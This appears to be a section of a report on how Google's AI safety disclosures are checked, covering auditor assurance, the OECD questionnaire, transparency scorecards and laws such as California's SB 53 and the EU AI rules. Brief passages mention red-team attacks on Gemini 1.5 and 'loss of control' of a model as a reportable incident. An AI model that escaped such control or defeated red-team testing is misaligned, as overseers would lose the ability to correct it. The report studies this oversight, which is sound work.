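Readers of the full environmental report could easily miss the limits of its assurance. Ernst & Young expressed no conclusion on anything outside the tables it reviewed, including Google's progress towards its targets. This matters because Google chooses what counts towards them. ESG Dive reported that Google leaves out some food purchasing and some goods and services bought for Alphabet because it says they are peripheral or that it has little influence over them. Ernst & Young checked Alphabet's total but not Google's narrower one.

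The letter also shows how a company can publish a total while keeping its components confidential. Alphabet combined the emissions from its capital goods with those from the products it sells, for reasons of business confidentiality, and published a single figure of about 9 million tonnes. Google could similarly publish a yearly total of AI refusals, which would not identify any customer or product.

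Ernst & Young could check Google's emissions figures because an established standard, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, defines what an emission is and which ones to include. Google's ISO certificates and Coalfire's rating of its cloud platform cover procedures, so they don't confirm the figures in a yearly AI report. An accountant could not confirm a figure such as "over 350 exercises" unless Google first defined what counts as an exercise.

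### A fixed questionnaire

The yearly reports also appear in a more structured disclosure, Google's answers to an OECD questionnaire. The OECD created the questionnaire so that companies could explain how they follow the voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Google (2025) submitted its answers on 22 April 2025, eleven weeks after publishing its February report.

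Google cites that report to support several of its answers on the form. It links to page 8 for how it classifies risks, page 11 for testing and page 14 for handling incidents. The answer on incidents also repeats page 14's claim about mature incident management almost word for word. These links help readers find the source, but they add no evidence, since Google wrote both documents.

The questionnaire is still useful because Google doesn't choose the questions. Asked what "caveats" apply to its measurements of risk, Google listed things it tests and mentioned a new benchmark, but gave no caveat about the results. Readers couldn't see this gap in an essay, but here the question appears above the answer.

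Some answers are better than the corresponding parts of the yearly report. Google explained how the Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds, which the February report had left out. It also described the outside testing of Gemini 1.5 in some detail, but did not summarise the findings. The testers, who included a government body, designed their own methods, including manual and automated attacks. Some worked full-time and others one or two days a week, and they reported to the development team and Google's governance groups.

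Because companies fill in the same questionnaire, their answers can also be compared. Microsoft described three categories of use: restricted uses, which it limits; sensitive uses, which employees must report to a central office; and unsupported uses, which it advises customers to avoid. Google, by contrast, had removed its list of ruled-out applications two months before it completed the questionnaire.

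The companies still supply the answers themselves. Research on the TCFD suggests what to expect from a voluntary framework. Google's repeated use of the February report is a mild example of a company fitting existing material to a new form. Microsoft reports that it helped develop a second version of the questionnaire, which is shorter, covers more kinds of companies and adds questions on AI agents.

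### Two outside scorecards

A scorecard goes further than a questionnaire because outsiders decide both what to ask and whether the answer is good enough. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, awards up to 100 points for 100 pieces of information, ranging from a model's training data and computing power to its effects after release.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the average scores. Google's own scores in the index moved much less:

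| Edition | Average | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 40 |
| 2024 | 58 | 47 |
| 2025 | 40 | 41 |

Stanford HAI concluded that AI companies grew less transparent in 2025, with major gaps on training data, computing resources and effects after release. The drop in scores probably overstates the change, because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies that disclose very little. IBM still scored 95 on the new indicators, and Google has stayed close to the middle.

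The yearly reports could have earned Google only a few of its points in this index. Most indicators concern one flagship model, and the reports do not describe the data Google trained Gemini on or give the amount of energy the training used. A good model card earns more points than a description of company-wide governance.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind received a C overall, behind Anthropic and OpenAI with C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

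The institute's opinions affect which questions it asks, and a letter grade doesn't show many of the judgements behind it. Even so, its July 2025 index credited Google DeepMind as one of only three companies out of seven that reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. Google earned that credit mostly through its documents about the framework and individual models, because the February 2025 edition of its progress report gave no results for Gemini.

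### What the law now requires

Since 2025, some disclosure about frontier risk has stopped being voluntary.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models. Google must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

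SB 53 also changes the incentives for vague reporting. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The fine is small for Google, but a state finding that it had misled the public about catastrophic risk would hurt it more.

The law doesn't require an independent audit, so the state mostly relies on what the company writes. It also sets a fairly high bar for which critical safety incidents must be reported. Loss of control of a model, for example, counts if it causes death or bodily injury. The Gemini breach in May 2026 would probably not have qualified on that ground.

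European Union rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Google must publish a summary of the content it used for training, one of the subjects on which companies score lowest in the transparency index. For its most powerful models, it must also test for and reduce severe risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

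Google has signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, it sends the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each of these models and normally has to involve independent evaluators. Regulators therefore see much more than the public does. They can also demand documents and test a model themselves to check Google's claims, but readers of its yearly reports can't see the results.

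Illinois goes beyond California by requiring audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Google's AI safety work would then get scrutiny closer to what its emissions already get. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors must check and how much of their findings is published. An auditor could confirm that Google followed its own framework without confirming that the framework is strict enough.

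None of these laws requires the yearly report or a count of projects that reviewers refused, so Google can still decide what the reports contain. The laws concern models and severe risks, so a credit-scoring deal or a surveillance contract would mostly fall outside them.

Google signed **the White House accord** of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. If Google keeps its promise, an outside auditor will examine its controls before Illinois requires an audit. Google's shareholders and users will learn little from the audit unless Google publishes the auditor's conclusion, as it does with Ernst & Young's.
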